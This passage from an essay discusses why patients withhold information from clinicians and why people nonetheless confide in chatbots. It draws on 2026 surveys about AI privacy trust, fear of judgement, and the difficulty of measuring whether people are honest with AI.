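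Patients were especially likely to keep quiet when they disagreed with a recommendation or had misunderstood an instruction. Their most common reasons included not wanting the clinician to judge them and not wanting to hear how harmful their behaviour was.

The premise that the person cares only about what the helper does is false when the person fears judgement. These patients also care what the clinician thinks of them, like the office worker who was embarrassed to like a warm room.

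Hearing about the harm is different, because lecturing is an action the clinician takes. The patient may be better off next year for having heard the lecture and still not want it today, like the smoker who hid a craving from an assistant that served their calmer preferences. Some patients may also prefer not to know, as Alice did when she avoided a blood test that could have weakened her resolve.

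People may disagree with a recommendation for two reasons, which the surveys don't separate. A patient who stops taking a drug may think it doesn't work, in which case they and the clinician hold different beliefs about the world. Or they may agree that it works but mind the side effects more than the clinician assumes. In that case, the clinician is acting on the wrong θ and will keep doing so if the patient says nothing.

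The most surprising patients are those who kept quiet when they hadn't understood their instructions. They needed the explanation, and the clinician would simply have explained again. Silence presumably spared them only the embarrassment of asking. If so, a small discomfort at being known can be enough to keep people from speaking up, even when both sides want the same action.

### Confiding in chatbots

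For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February. Roughly seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3 per cent expected AI to make it more secure. About six in ten lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

Many people confide in chatbots anyway. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in May who had used chatbots for social or emotional purposes. The survey, for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, counted amusement among these purposes as well as romance and loneliness, and 27 per cent of adults who use the internet had used chatbots in this way. Of those surveyed, 73 per cent said they were open and honest with AI, and 8 per cent disagreed. The Center reports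 that 39 per cent had told AI things they wouldn't tell other people. Yet only 31 per cent had a lot of trust that their chats were private, and 39 per cent had little or none.

Part of the explanation is that the second survey covered only chatbot users, so it missed the most distrustful people. About half of the adults in Pew's survey never used a chatbot, so they withheld everything from it, and privacy was one of their main reasons. Trust also rises with use. In the Elon survey, 47 per cent of heavy users had a lot of trust in the privacy of their chats, compared with 8 per cent of light users. Trust may lead people to use chatbots more, or regular use may make them more trusting.

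People also seem to fear different things from a chatbot and a clinician. In the written answers published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, people who confide in AI repeatedly say that it doesn't judge them. Among the non-users Pew surveyed, fewer than one in five gave fear of judgement as a reason for staying away. That fear keeps many patients from speaking openly to a clinician, but it is low with chatbots, so a person can distrust the company and still find it easier to tell its chatbot about a rash.

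A chatbot also has less power over the person. One respondent with severe mental health problems tells a chatbot how bad things get, including thoughts of suicide, but doesn't tell their therapist for fear of being forced into inpatient treatment. The chatbot can't commit anyone to hospital, which makes it easier to confide in but may also leave the patient without help they need.

Other people may confide in chatbots because they don't know how their conversations can be used. In DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey*, 53 per cent of 1,944 American adults didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only a quarter knew that courts or the police could obtain their chats. This is weaker evidence than the other two surveys, because DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, offers its own private chatbot service and didn't weight the results. If the figures are roughly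 right, many people have misjudged the harm on which the disclosure threshold depends.

### Asking people whether they are honest

People who say they are honest with a chatbot may mean different things by it. In the Elon survey, 26 per cent agreed that they sometimes say things because they think AI expects it, and 24 per cent felt pressure to respond in certain ways. Among heavy users, 84 per cent called themselves open and honest, but 41 per cent reported saying things they thought AI expected. Those figures add up to 125 per cent, so at least about a quarter of heavy users must have agreed with both statements.

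They may have been thinking of "please" and "thank you", of playing along in a role-play, or of answers they knew were false. Rainie and Husser also found that 75 per cent of respondents believed that AI learns from its encounters with them. But someone who believes this and says what AI expects isn't necessarily lying. To identify a lie, a researcher would have to know what the person really prefers, what they told the chatbot, and what they wanted it to believe.

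People with something to hide may also hide it from researchers. Several respondents to the Elon survey who confide in AI refused to describe what they tell it. One asked, "Um, if I don't tell other people why would I tell it to you?"

Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning people preferences to report. Researchers could check what people conveyed about coloured tiles and mushrooms because they had set the values. But assigned values give people no reason to feel ashamed or to worry about who might buy a record of them. The experiments that measure honesty best therefore leave out the main reasons patients give for staying silent.
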